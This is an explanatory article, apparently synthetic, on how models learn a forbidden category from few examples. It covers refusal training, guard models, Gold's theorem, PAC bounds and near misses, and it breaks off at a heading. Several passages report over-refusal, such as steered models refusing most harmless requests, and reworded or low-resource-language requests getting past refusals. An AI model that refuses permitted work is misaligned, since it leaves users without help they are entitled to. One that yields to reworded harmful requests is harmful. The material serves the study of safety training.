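# Learning a forbidden category from a handful of negative examples

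## What is a forbidden category, and what counts as a negative example?

A forbidden category is a class of requests, outputs or actions that a learner should avoid, including ones it has never seen. The learner may be a child, a spam filter or a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in reply to a request). It is given a limited number of labelled examples and expected to classify the rest correctly. Psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how to learn a category from examples, which they call concept learning. It is now a practical problem for companies that train language models to refuse dangerous requests.

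Suppose a developer shows a model three requests that it must decline: one asks how to break into a neighbour's house, one asks for a forged prescription, and one asks for a letter threatening a witness. A user then wants help talking a confused elderly aunt into signing over her savings. Most people would group this request with the other three because all four serve a crime. But the three examples fit "burglary, forgery and intimidation" as well as they fit "crimes", and a model that learned the narrower category would not treat the request about the aunt as forbidden. The examples also fit "anything about locks, drugs or witnesses", and a model that learned that category would refuse to help a locksmith's apprentice who asked about locks.

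### Fine-tuning, refusal training and guard models

A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) distinguish fine-tuning on good answers from a final phase in which human preferences steer the model. They point out that the model is trained on bad answers marked as bad only in that final phase.

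Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with responses that decline them. Some training sets also include an answer the model should not give. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built such a set for *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Each item contains a request, a preferred refusal and a rejected unsafe answer, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the unsafe answer.

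OpenAI traditionally trained its models to either comply with a request in full or refuse it outright, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). With GPT-5, the company switched to judging the model's answers, so the forbidden category now contains outputs rather than requests. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a partial answer that keeps within the policy can get a substantial one.

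A guard model is a separate classifier that labels requests or responses as harmful or harmless. The developer blocks what it flags and leaves the language model unchanged. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) argue for this arrangement in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* because safety rules differ between organisations and countries, and retraining a language model for each new concern is expensive. Their guards have between 22 and 304 million weights, while several well-known guards have seven or eight billion. They also give two test sentences, "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?" A guard that has learned to react to the verb "kill" wrongly flags the second as harmful.

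### What "negative" means

The word "negative" has two nearly opposite uses in the literature on learning from examples.

In concept learning, a negative example is one that does not belong to the class being learned. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, describe a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch is from toy-block structures, some of which its teacher labelled as not arches. The label did not mean that anything was wrong with the structure.

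Contrastive training uses the word "negative" in much the same way. It teaches a network to place similar things close together and dissimilar things far apart, and in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) a negative is one half of a dissimilar pair. Negatives are needed because a network trained only to pull matching items together could succeed by putting everything in the same place, as *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) explains.

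In work on language models, a negative example is usually an instance of the bad behaviour, so it belongs to the category the model should avoid. Hamdan and Yuret use the term for false, undesirable, unsafe or low-quality outputs.

| Field | What the learner is learning to pick out | What the field calls a negative | Its counterpart when the class is a forbidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston's concept learning | Arches | A structure that is not an arch | Something permitted |
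| Contrastive training | Items that match a given item | An item that does not match | Something permitted |
| Refusal and preference training | Behaviour to avoid | An unwanted answer | Something forbidden |

"Negative example" has two uses because people apply it to opposite sides of the same boundary. Hamdan and Yuret trained models on science questions such as which substance is a compound, where "table salt" is right and "salt water" is wrong. "Salt water" is outside the class of correct answers and inside the class of answers to avoid, so they can fairly cite Winston as a forerunner. Both Winston and Hamdan and Yuret found that negatives close to the boundary teach the most, but applying either result elsewhere requires checking which class the learner was acquiring. For a forbidden category, following Winston's result would mean collecting harmless requests that look harmful, while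 following Hamdan and Yuret's would mean collecting bad answers that look good.

From here on, a violation is a labelled example of something inside the forbidden category, and "negative example" on its own means a violation. A permitted example is a labelled example of something outside the category. A near miss differs in one or very few relevant respects from an example with the opposite label. This is close to the definition Winston gave for arches in *Learning*, a lecture at MIT. A near miss on the allowed side, such as the question about the computer process, is a permitted neighbour.

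### The two errors

A learner can miss a violation or block something permitted. A language model makes the second mistake when it declines a harmless request, which is usually called over-refusal.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem for a model that should refuse to help with political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about an election. Let Ω be the set of all political requests and *H* the subset that the model should refuse. The ideal rule *T*(*x*) equals 1 when a request *x* is in *H* and 0 when it is not. A trained model refuses *x* with probability *B*(*x*). The chance of a miss is therefore 1 − *B*(*x*) for a request inside *H*, and the chance of over-refusal is *B*(*x*) for a request outside it. Training on refusals raises *B* inside *H* but can also raise it elsewhere in Ω.

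A test made up only of harmful requests therefore cannot distinguish a model that refuses only those requests from one that refuses everything. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) illustrates this by comparing ways to make Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, refuse requests connected with crime. One method, activation steering, adds a fixed refusal signal to the model's internal activity on every request. The paper's own method, also called C-ΔΘ, permanently changes fewer than 5% of the model's weights. The counts below rescale the paper's percentages to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

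| Version of the model | Harmful, refused | Harmful, not refused | Harmless, not refused | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 348 | 652 | at least 986 | at most 14 |
| Activation steering | 902 | 98 | 320 | 680 |
| C-ΔΘ | 908 | 92 | 972 | 28 |

The two altered versions perform equally well when tested on harmful requests alone, but one of them has become useless for most ordinary purposes. The unaltered model does best when tested on harmless requests alone, even though it lets through almost two-thirds of the harmful ones.

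Equal columns also understate how much over-refusal matters in use, because most requests are harmless. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the steered model would refuse 67,320 of the harmless ones. C-ΔΘ would refuse 2,772 harmless requests, about three times the 908 harmful ones it would refuse.

### How far avoidance has to reach

A model may decline everything it should in one test but fail another because the second test's requests differ more from the training examples. A request can differ in four distinct ways. It can be a new instance of a known kind, use a new wording or language, belong to an unseen kind, or appear in a new setting. One request can differ in several of these ways at once. *UniGuard* (2026), a work on guard models, similarly advises auditors to check a guard across domains, languages and agent frameworks, and to count both false positives and false negatives.

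The shortest distance is to a new instance of a known kind, such as a request about a different burglary when the training set already contains burglary requests. Refusal training works well in this case. Krasnodębska and colleagues began with versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that had lost their refusal behaviour. They measured the harmful-compliance rate (often called the attack success rate), which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The smaller model's rate in English was 74.71%. After training on 2,889 English items covering 14 kinds of crime, it fell to 0.94% on new English requests of the same kinds. The original Llama had already learned to refuse, so the training may have revived that behaviour as much as taught a new one.

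Rewording a request can undo a refusal even when the substance stays the same. Yuan and colleagues sent o3, an OpenAI model with conventional refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model fully answered the neutrally phrased request and declined the one that sounded more like a plan. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorts unsafe requests into 44 categories and rewrites them in 20 ways to separate this kind of failure from failures across a whole topic.

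A change of language is a larger step, and the evidence on whether training carries over is mixed. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger Llama model on English alone, it answered 0.05% of harmful requests in English but 19.80% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve of their languages reduced the Slovenian rate to 1.47%. They conclude that English-only training is not enough. However, their smaller model did slightly better after English-only training, answering an average of 2.52% of harmful requests across the twelve languages, compared with 3.52% after training on all twelve. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes mainly from the larger model.

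Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little text online. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in a group that included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests in those languages, but the signal for harmful ones was weaker and often fell below the level associated with refusal. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved a classifier that read this signal. When a model already separates the two kinds of request, a handful of examples can help a lot because they only have to adjust a threshold.

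The aunt's savings are a case of an unseen kind, a sub-type of the forbidden category with no example in the training data. Whether a kind counts as unseen depends on how finely the category is divided. One heading in a scheme with 14 kinds may cover several kinds in a scheme with 44, so the difficulty of a test on "new" kinds depends on the scheme. Over-refusal can also look like success on unseen kinds. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse only manipulative political requests, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on a set of safe but alarming-sounding requests rose from 2% to 74%, so the drop in unsafe answers doesn't show that the model extended what it learned from one kind of harm to many.

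Finally, the request may stay the same while the setting changes. A model that learned to refuse in conversation may later work as an agent that calls tools, for example to place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The lowest rate makes Command R 7B look safer than it was, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and made an unsafe call each time. The comparison also mixes a change in setting with a change in wording, since the versions with tools named specific tools.

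Models trained on written refusals sometimes also learn not to call tools for forbidden requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports this for three combinations of model and training recipe, with no harm to the ordinary behaviour tested, though each result comes from a single training run. Two other models, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stopped calling the tool for harmless requests too.

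## Can examples alone fix where a forbidden category ends?

Examples alone cannot fix the boundary. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible requests and a developer labels three of them as violations. Each of the other 997 could be forbidden or permitted, so 2⁹⁹⁷ categories fit the labels. Exactly half of those categories include any given unlabelled request, such as the one about the aunt's savings. Labelling a hundred other requests would eliminate most of the categories, but half of those left would still include the request about the aunt.

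Two extreme categories fit any set of violations. One forbids only the items shown, so a model that learned it from three examples would decline those three requests and answer everything else. The other forbids everything. Permitted examples rule out the second category, but they don't rule out one that forbids everything except the requests labelled as permitted.

To choose among the surviving categories, a learner needs what machine-learning researchers call a bias, a term that doesn't imply unfairness here. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the examples, as quoted in a survey by Gordon and desJardins. A bias can rule out some categories or rank them, for instance by putting simple ones first. People have biases too, and tend to favour narrower categories as similar examples accumulate.

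Every learner needs a bias. *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, includes the standard proof, the no-free-lunch theorem. If a learner sees *m* examples from a domain of 2*m* items, at least half the domain remains unseen. However the learner labels those unseen items, the labels will be wrong for some possible category. A bias that works well for one category therefore works badly for another.

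### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold asked in 1967 what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. Gold studied languages, which the theory treats as sets of strings, so the results also apply to sets of requests. The learner receives one item at a time and, after each one, guesses what the whole set is. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again. Gold called this identification in the limit.

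Gold compared two ways of presenting a language to a learner. A "text" contains only members of the language, and every member appears at least once. An "informant" goes through all possible strings and labels each as in or out. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, no learner can identify from a text the class of regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. From an informant, a learner can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a far larger class. If the set to be learned is a forbidden category, a text contains violations but no permitted examples.

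The proof needs only a chain of categories, each inside the next. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets it out in general form, and a numbered list of requests makes it concrete. Suppose the list is endless. Category C₁ forbids only request 1, C₂ forbids requests 1 and 2, and so on, while C∞ forbids every request on the list. The learner knows that the true category is one of these. A hostile teacher then proceeds as follows:

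1. The teacher shows request 1 repeatedly until the learner settles on C₁. If the learner never does, it has failed to learn C₁.
2. The teacher then adds request 2 and shows both until the learner settles on C₂. Everything shown so far is consistent with C₂, because C₂ contains all of C₁.
3. The teacher continues in the same way with C₃, C₄ and the rest.
4. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, the teacher keeps showing items from that stage's category, and the learner never identifies it. If the learner never gets stuck, the teacher eventually shows every request on the list. That is a complete presentation of C∞, but the learner has kept changing its guess and so has not learned C∞.

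Every learner therefore fails on at least one category in the chain. A learner that forbids only what it has seen will eventually get each of C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on right, but never C∞. One that forbids everything gets only C∞ right, and it can never learn from violations that it is wrong about the others.

Permitted examples remove the difficulty. With an informant, the learner can guess C∞ until a permitted request appears, then forbid only the requests numbered below the lowest permitted one seen so far. If the true category is C₇, the informant will eventually label request 8 as permitted, and the learner will be right from then on.

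Johnson corrects several misreadings of the theorem. It applies to every possible learner, including one that prefers simple hypotheses or treats the long absence of some kind of item as evidence against it, though some psychologists took it to cover only learners without biases. The learner has to exclude some of the categories in the chain from the start, and merely preferring some to others does not help. The difficulty also does not come from complicated categories. If no two candidates share a member, a single violation identifies the right one, even when there are infinitely many candidates.

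In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of categories a learner can identify from members alone. Each category must have a finite "telltale" set of members that no smaller category inside it contains in full. C∞ has no telltale, because any finite set of its requests also fits inside some Cₙ. A learner can therefore infer a broad category from a few violations only if it has already ruled out the narrower categories that would also explain them.

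Johnson also doubts that the theorem has much bearing on how children learn to speak. The theorem requires success against every possible teacher, including perverse ones that no child meets, and it allows the learner unlimited time. The problem is harder with a fixed number of examples. A learner that must be right after *n* examples can fail even with just two overlapping categories, because the teacher can use all *n* on items that both contain. For the same reason, a thousand more requests about burglary, forgery and intimidation would not show whether the forbidden category is those three offences or all crimes.

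### Learning from permitted examples

A learner may be able to stay on the permitted side of a boundary without knowing where it is. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's task so that the learner only has to produce new members of the language instead of naming it. They proved that this is possible from members alone for every countable collection of languages (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Their algorithm moves towards narrower candidate languages until it generates from one that lies wholly inside the true language.

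The generator may then never produce some valid strings, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) note in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. If the language is the set of permitted outputs, a model could in principle learn to produce only permitted outputs without ever seeing a violation. But it would do so by keeping to a narrow part of what is allowed, so it could refuse many requests that it should answer.

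Judging another system's output is harder. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that must determine whether a language model ever produces false statements. The detector receives a stream of correct statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. If false statements are the violations, the detector starts with only permitted examples, whereas Gold's learner starts with only violations when the set to be learned is a forbidden category.

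Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector can succeed only on collections that a learner could identify from members alone, which excludes most collections of interest. Suppose a model produces every true statement and one false one. The stream of true statements will never contradict the hypothesis that the false one is also true. A detector that could still catch the model could reject candidate collections that are slightly too large, which Gold's learner cannot do.

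The example given of a collection of sets that no learner can identify is mistaken, though the theorem does not depend on it. The collection consists of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner can identify any of these sets by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, because the guess will be correct once the set's smallest number appears.

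Labelled incorrect statements change the result. Karbasi and colleagues proved that the detector can succeed for every countable collection if it sees every possible statement marked correct or incorrect. In their proof, the detector keeps a list of the incorrect statements it has seen and reports a problem if the model would produce any of them. If the model makes incorrect statements, one of them will eventually appear on the list.

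This detector never generalises. It checks only against the violations it has been shown, as in the first of the two extremes, and succeeds because the stream eventually contains every violation. Karbasi and colleagues present the theorem as support for training on human feedback. It does support using violations, but gives no reason to think that a small number is enough. Like Gold's, the theorem is a result in the limit and does not specify how many examples are needed, which Karbasi and colleagues list as an open question.

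### When permitted and harmful examples overlap

Some of the text collected for pretraining is harmful, so it can't all be treated as examples of what is permitted. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) studied a learner in a similar position. The learner receives strings from a true language, labelled 1, and strings from a harmful language, labelled 0. It should produce new strings that belong to the true language but not to the harmful one. The two languages can overlap, so a string labelled 1 may still be harmful, and may appear later labelled 0.

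They first proved that no learner can identify the safe set in every case. Suppose the true language contains all the integers. The even numbers from zero upwards are always harmful, and the harmful set may also include −1, or −1 and −2, and so on, or every negative number. These possible harmful sets form a chain like Gold's. Each time the learner settles on the right answer for one of them, an adversary reveals that one more negative number is harmful.

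In Anastasopoulos and colleagues' construction, the learner seems to fail because it never gets confirmation that any number is safe. They attribute the failure to the learner seeing only a subset of the negative examples, but the adversary eventually shows every harmful number. Every integer carries a label of 1, so the learner is effectively learning from violations alone, and Gold's argument applies directly. Unlabelled ordinary text may fall short in the same way if nobody has checked which parts of it are permitted.

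They also proved that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, although ordinary generation is easier than identification. The proof turns any safe generator into a learner of the kind that Gold ruled out. The learner gives the generator two candidate languages, treating the first as true and the second as harmful. If the generator can produce a string that belongs only to the first, the second does not contain the first. By repeating this test, the learner could sort its candidates so that smaller languages come before the larger ones containing them, and then always guess the first that fits the examples.

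A cautious strategy works if the learner knows in advance that every possible pair of true and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner can then assume the smallest true language and the largest harmful language that fit the examples, and still have safe strings to produce. Without this guarantee, the same strategy can rule out every output even though safe ones exist.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable. They give "all strings containing the word bomb" as an example of a harmful language that should be easy to avoid. Even if that category is easy to learn, it is a poor definition of harm because it would block a history of the Blitz and let through a request for poison.

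A guarantee in the limit also doesn't ensure that a task is feasible in practice. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) found that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's task requires an infeasible number of examples even for regular languages.

### How many examples are enough?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, does give a number. It lets the learner be wrong about a small share ε of cases, and lets it miss even that target with a small probability δ. In return it makes two assumptions. The examples are a random sample, and the true category is one of a fixed set *H* of candidate rules. Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton course taught by Robert Schapire, gives the standard bound for a learner that picks any rule agreeing with all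 *m* examples:

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |*H*| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

In the derivation, a rule is bad if it is wrong about more than ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with *m* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all *m* examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

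Suppose a developer describes each request by 20 yes/no features, such as whether it names a victim and whether it is about fiction. A conjunction is a rule that forbids a request when certain features have certain values, for example "names a victim and is not about fiction". For each feature, the rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is 21.97, and requiring 95% confidence adds ln 20, or 3.00. Dividing the total by an allowed error of 0.01 gives 2,497, so about 2,500 random examples are enough.

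The result depends heavily on which rules the learner considers. The table uses the same 1% error and 95% confidence throughout.

| Candidate rules over 20 features | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions that can only require a yes | 2²⁰ | 1,686 |
| All conjunctions | 3²⁰ | 2,497 |
| Up to 14 conjunctions, forbidding whatever any of them forbids | At most 3²⁸⁰ | 31,061 |
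| Every possible rule | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | About 72.7 million |

The third row is closer to a real safety policy, which covers several kinds of harm. The bound on the number of examples grows almost in proportion to the number of kinds. In the last row, the learner assumes nothing about the rule. The 20 features have only 1,048,576 combinations, so the bound is about 70 times the number of distinct cases.

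The more rules a learner chooses among, the more examples it needs, because some rules will fit by luck. Cofer describes a classroom exercise in which Schapire's students wrote down guesses for a list of yes/no labels. The best set of guesses matched eight of the first ten labels but only six of the next ten. Schapire had produced the labels by flipping coins, so there was no rule to find.

The 2,500 examples are enough however the requests are distributed, even if the learner picks the worst rule that fits the examples. Many learners will need fewer, and a teacher who chooses the examples can often manage with far fewer. But the bound assumes that one of the conjunctions is exactly right. If none is, then by a related bound, about 125,000 examples are enough to ensure that the chosen rule's true error is at most one percentage point above its error on the examples.

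A 1% error target also allows a rule to miss every harmful request if only 1% of requests are harmful. A random sample of 2,500 requests would then contain about 25 violations, and a rare kind of harm might not appear at all. A developer can collect extra violations, but the guarantee then applies to the altered mixture of requests rather than the one users send.

The guarantee holds only if test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, calls this the "Consistent Distribution Assumption". Cases of a kind absent from training violate it, and detectors designed to recognise unknown classes have limits too. Suppose one of the 20 features records whether the victim is a relative of the user, and the answer is no in every training example. A rule against defrauding strangers and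 a rule against defrauding anyone would give the same answers on all 2,500 examples, and on 2.5 million drawn in the same way, but they would differ on the aunt's savings because she is a relative. A single labelled request to defraud a relative would show which rule is right.

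## Why does a near miss teach more than a distant example?

The request to defraud a relative settles the question because it differs from the earlier examples in the one respect where the two rules disagree. Patrick Winston built the arch-learning program around such examples. The program was the subject of Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which was published in 1975.

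### Winston's arch program

The program turned each scene of toy blocks into a network of the blocks and the relations between them, such as "supports" and "touches". The network left out sizes and exact positions, so two arches that looked different could have the same description. Minsky and Papert (1971) take the program through four scenes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

The first scene shows two upright bricks with a third lying across them, and the teacher labels it an arch. The program stores the network as its description of an arch, but the description doesn't yet mark which parts matter. In the second scene the uprights touch each other, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds the extra "touches" relation and marks it as one an arch must not have. In the third scene the uprights no longer support the top brick, and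 again the teacher says this is not an arch. The program changes "supports" to "must support".

The fourth scene has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher calls it an arch. The program's description is now too narrow, so it replaces "brick" with "prism", the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges. If the teacher had used a pyramid, the program would have needed "object", which covers every block. After four scenes, its description of an arch is a prism supported by two upright blocks that do not touch.

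Winston told the MIT class that new arches always loosen the description and near misses always tighten it. According to Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, a new arch can differ from the stored description in any number of ways, because the program can relax every requirement the arch doesn't meet. A structure that is not an arch may differ in only one way. If the uprights touched and the top brick also lay on the floor, the program could not determine which change kept the structure from being an arch.

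The number of differences between two examples depends on how they are described. Taking the top brick away removes two "supports" relations, one for each upright, but Winston treats this as a single kind of difference. Doubling the size of every block changes the whole picture but not the network that describes it.

Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, describe this kind of learning as moving two bounds. The lower bound covers what the learner already knows to be in the category, and only members of the category move it. The upper bound limits how broad the category can be, and only non-members move it. They also showed that a learner that keeps both bounds reaches the same result whatever the order of the examples. Winston's program kept a single description, and Minsky and Papert concede that a bad order could put it "irreparably off the track".

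### Finding near misses without a teacher

McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) point out in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that Winston's program needed a teacher who knew how it represented a concept and told it which examples were near misses. The program also kept only one description per concept, so it could not learn a category with alternatives, such as "burglary or forgery". Winston had tested it only on blocks.

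McLure and colleagues wrote a program called ALIGN that finds its own near misses. When it receives a labelled example, it searches its memory for similar examples with a different label and treats any pair above a set level of similarity as a near miss. A relation that appears only in the category member becomes a possible requirement, and one that appears only in the non-member becomes a possible prohibition. Many of these guesses are wrong because the two examples may differ in several ways, so ALIGN drops any that later members of the category contradict. It also sorts the members into clusters, each with its own conditions, so it can learn a category that has different ways to qualify.

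The first test of ALIGN used 44 sketches of things such as arches, bridges and triangles. A version without near misses classified 55% correctly, and ALIGN improved on that by 7%, or at most three sketches. The second test used 60 regions circled on the map of a strategy game, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. ALIGN classified 77% correctly, compared with 62% for the version without near misses. Both figures are the best results across a range of similarity settings, so they probably overstate how well both programs perform.

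When McLure and colleagues chose too low a similarity setting for ALIGN, the program compared examples that were far apart and produced many conditions based on incidental differences. When they chose too high a setting, it formed smaller clusters and had less evidence for discarding bad conditions.

### Counting the rules that each example removes

A small calculation shows how quickly an example loses value with distance. Suppose a learner describes requests by four yes/no features:

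1. The user wants to get someone's money.
2. The plan relies on deceiving that person.
3. The person is a stranger.
4. The request calls for a written document.

The correct rule forbids a request when features 1 and 2 are both present. The learner knows only that the rule is a conjunction, which can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so it starts with 3⁴, or 81, candidates. The first violation, a request for a false invoice to send to strangers, has all four features, written 1111. The candidates that fit it require each feature to be present or ignore it, which leaves 2⁴, or 16, rules. The table shows how many of those 16 each request would remove if it came next.

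| Request | Features | Label | Rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on cheering up a sister | 0000 | Permitted | 1 |
| A fake pirate's letter for a public treasure hunt | 0111 | Permitted | 8 |
| An honest letter asking strangers to give to a charity | 1011 | Permitted | 8 |
| A lie to tell an aunt on the phone to get her savings | 1100 | Violation | 12 |

The request for advice about the sister removes only the rule that requires nothing and so forbids everything. Every other rule requires at least one feature that the request lacks, so it permits the request. The pirate's letter lacks only feature 1, so it removes every rule that doesn't require feature 1, which is half of all the rules.

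A permitted example that differs from the first violation in *d* features removes one in 2ᵈ of the remaining rules. With 20 features, the first violation leaves 1,048,576 rules. A permitted neighbour that differs in one feature removes half of them, while a permitted example that differs in ten removes about one in a thousand.

A second violation removes more rules when it differs more from the first. The lie to the aunt shares only two features with the invoice and removes 12 rules, while a violation that differed from the invoice in one feature would remove only eight. A teacher should therefore choose violations that are as unlike each other as possible, and permitted examples that are as close to the violations as possible.

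The two violations 1111 and 1100 together leave four possible rules. Adding the permitted example 0111 leaves two, and adding the permitted example 1011 leaves only the correct one. The same method works for any conjunction. If *k* features are relevant, the teacher needs two violations that differ in every irrelevant feature, plus one permitted neighbour for each relevant feature, for a total of *k* + 2 examples.

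### Teaching dimension

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) call this kind of count the teaching dimension. It is the number of examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest-to-teach rule in the collection. The examples must work for any learner that picks a rule consistent with them, so the teacher and learner can't agree on a code beforehand. For conjunctions the number is *k* + 2, or one fewer if every feature is relevant, because a single violation is then enough.

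They also proved that no smaller set is enough. If the teacher shows only *k* − 1 permitted examples, one can choose, for each example, a relevant feature that it lacks, and write a rule that requires only the chosen features. That rule permits all the permitted examples and forbids all the violations, but it leaves out at least one relevant feature. Each relevant feature therefore needs its own permitted example.

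Choosing the examples can greatly reduce labelling. In the earlier calculation with 20 features, about 2,500 random examples were enough to learn a conjunction, but five chosen examples are enough if three of the features are relevant. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, make the same comparison for six features and find that seven chosen examples are enough, compared with 96 random ones. The seven also identify the rule exactly, while the 96 allow it to be wrong in 10% of cases.

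The saving depends on a teacher who knows the rule and the features. Cakmak and Thomaz report that ordinary people do not naturally pick the best examples for a machine, though they do better with guidance. A learner could need even fewer examples if it could rely on the teacher to cooperate. *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning* shows that two examples are then enough for a conjunction with any number of features. For instance, the learner might reason that a helpful teacher would have varied every irrelevant feature, so whatever the two violations share must be required.

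For a conjunction, most of the examples the teacher needs are permitted neighbours, and more conditions require more of them. The proportions reverse for a rule that forbids a request if it has any one of *k* bad features. The teacher then needs two permitted examples and *k* violations, each with just one of the bad features.

A safety policy usually has both. Suppose it covers 14 kinds of harm and forbids each kind when three particular features are present. By a result of Goldman and Kearns, a teacher can convey this policy with 56 examples, one violation and three permitted neighbours for each kind of harm. The bound for random examples, with the same 20 features and 1% error as before, is 19,708.

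But the teacher can't leave out any of the 14 violations, because a rule that omits one kind of harm agrees with every example of the other 13. The learner must also know in advance that there are at most 14 kinds. Goldman and Kearns note that a teacher can force a learner to add a kind to its rule but can't show that there are no more.

Even an ideal teacher can't teach efficiently if the learner considers too many exceptions. Goldman and Kearns give a collection of rules in which one rule covers every item and, for each item, another rule covers everything except that item. If the items are 1,000 possible requests, a teacher who wants to convey that all of them are forbidden has to show all 1,000. Each example rules out only one exception, so no example is more useful than another.

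### Wrong answers in a language model

A language model may learn more from a near miss than from a distant example, even though it does not start with a list of candidate rules. Hamdan and Yuret tested this with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained two separate add-ons for Mistral-7B, an open model, one on questions paired with correct answers and the other on questions paired with wrong answers. Each add-on made the model more likely to give answers like those in its training examples.

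At test time, Hamdan and Yuret scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first add-on minus its log-likelihood under the second, and chose the option with the highest score. A wrong answer that sounds right may be likely under the first add-on, but its score is negative if it is even more likely under the second. Because the add-ons were separate, the researchers could vary the numbers of right and wrong answers independently.

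Most of the experiments used ARC, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral alone got 60% right. Training the first add-on on all the correct answers raised this to 66%, and including the second, trained on the same number of wrong answers, raised it to 81%. The jump came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one on average. The curve looked much the same when the original model replaced the first add-on, so that all the new training came from wrong answers.

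They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question about compounds, the plausible wrong answer was "salt water", one of the question's own options. The irrelevant one, "reduce the energy requirements", came from a different science question. The unrelated one, "is playing the piano", came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Plausible answers helped most, but even unrelated ones brought accuracy to 70%, more than correct answers alone achieved.

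The likelihoods suggest why plausible wrong answers were so useful. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The add-on trained only on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct answers less likely. The original model already gave correct answers a fairly high likelihood, so the wrong answers supplied examples from the other side of the boundary between correct and wrong.

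Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers "unlock latent knowledge" from pretraining. A few hundred wrong answers to some questions can't contain the facts needed to answer others, so the model must already have had those facts. If they are right, a few violations are enough only where pretraining has already taught the distinction.

The 70% from unrelated answers suggests that nearness to the boundary accounts for only part of the gain. An add-on trained on unrelated answers may just measure how common a phrase is, and subtracting its score would keep the model from favoring common phrases. The wrong options in the training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the second add-on could have learned what a wrong option tends to sound like. Hamdan and Yuret found similar jumps with two other models and with HellaSwag, but training and test questions came from the same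 benchmark there too.

All the tests were multiple choice, because a model with two add-ons can't easily write text. The model only had to rank a few options, one of which was right. But a model that refuses requests has to judge each request on its own, and a user may send a kind that the developer never thought of.

### When minimal edits mislead

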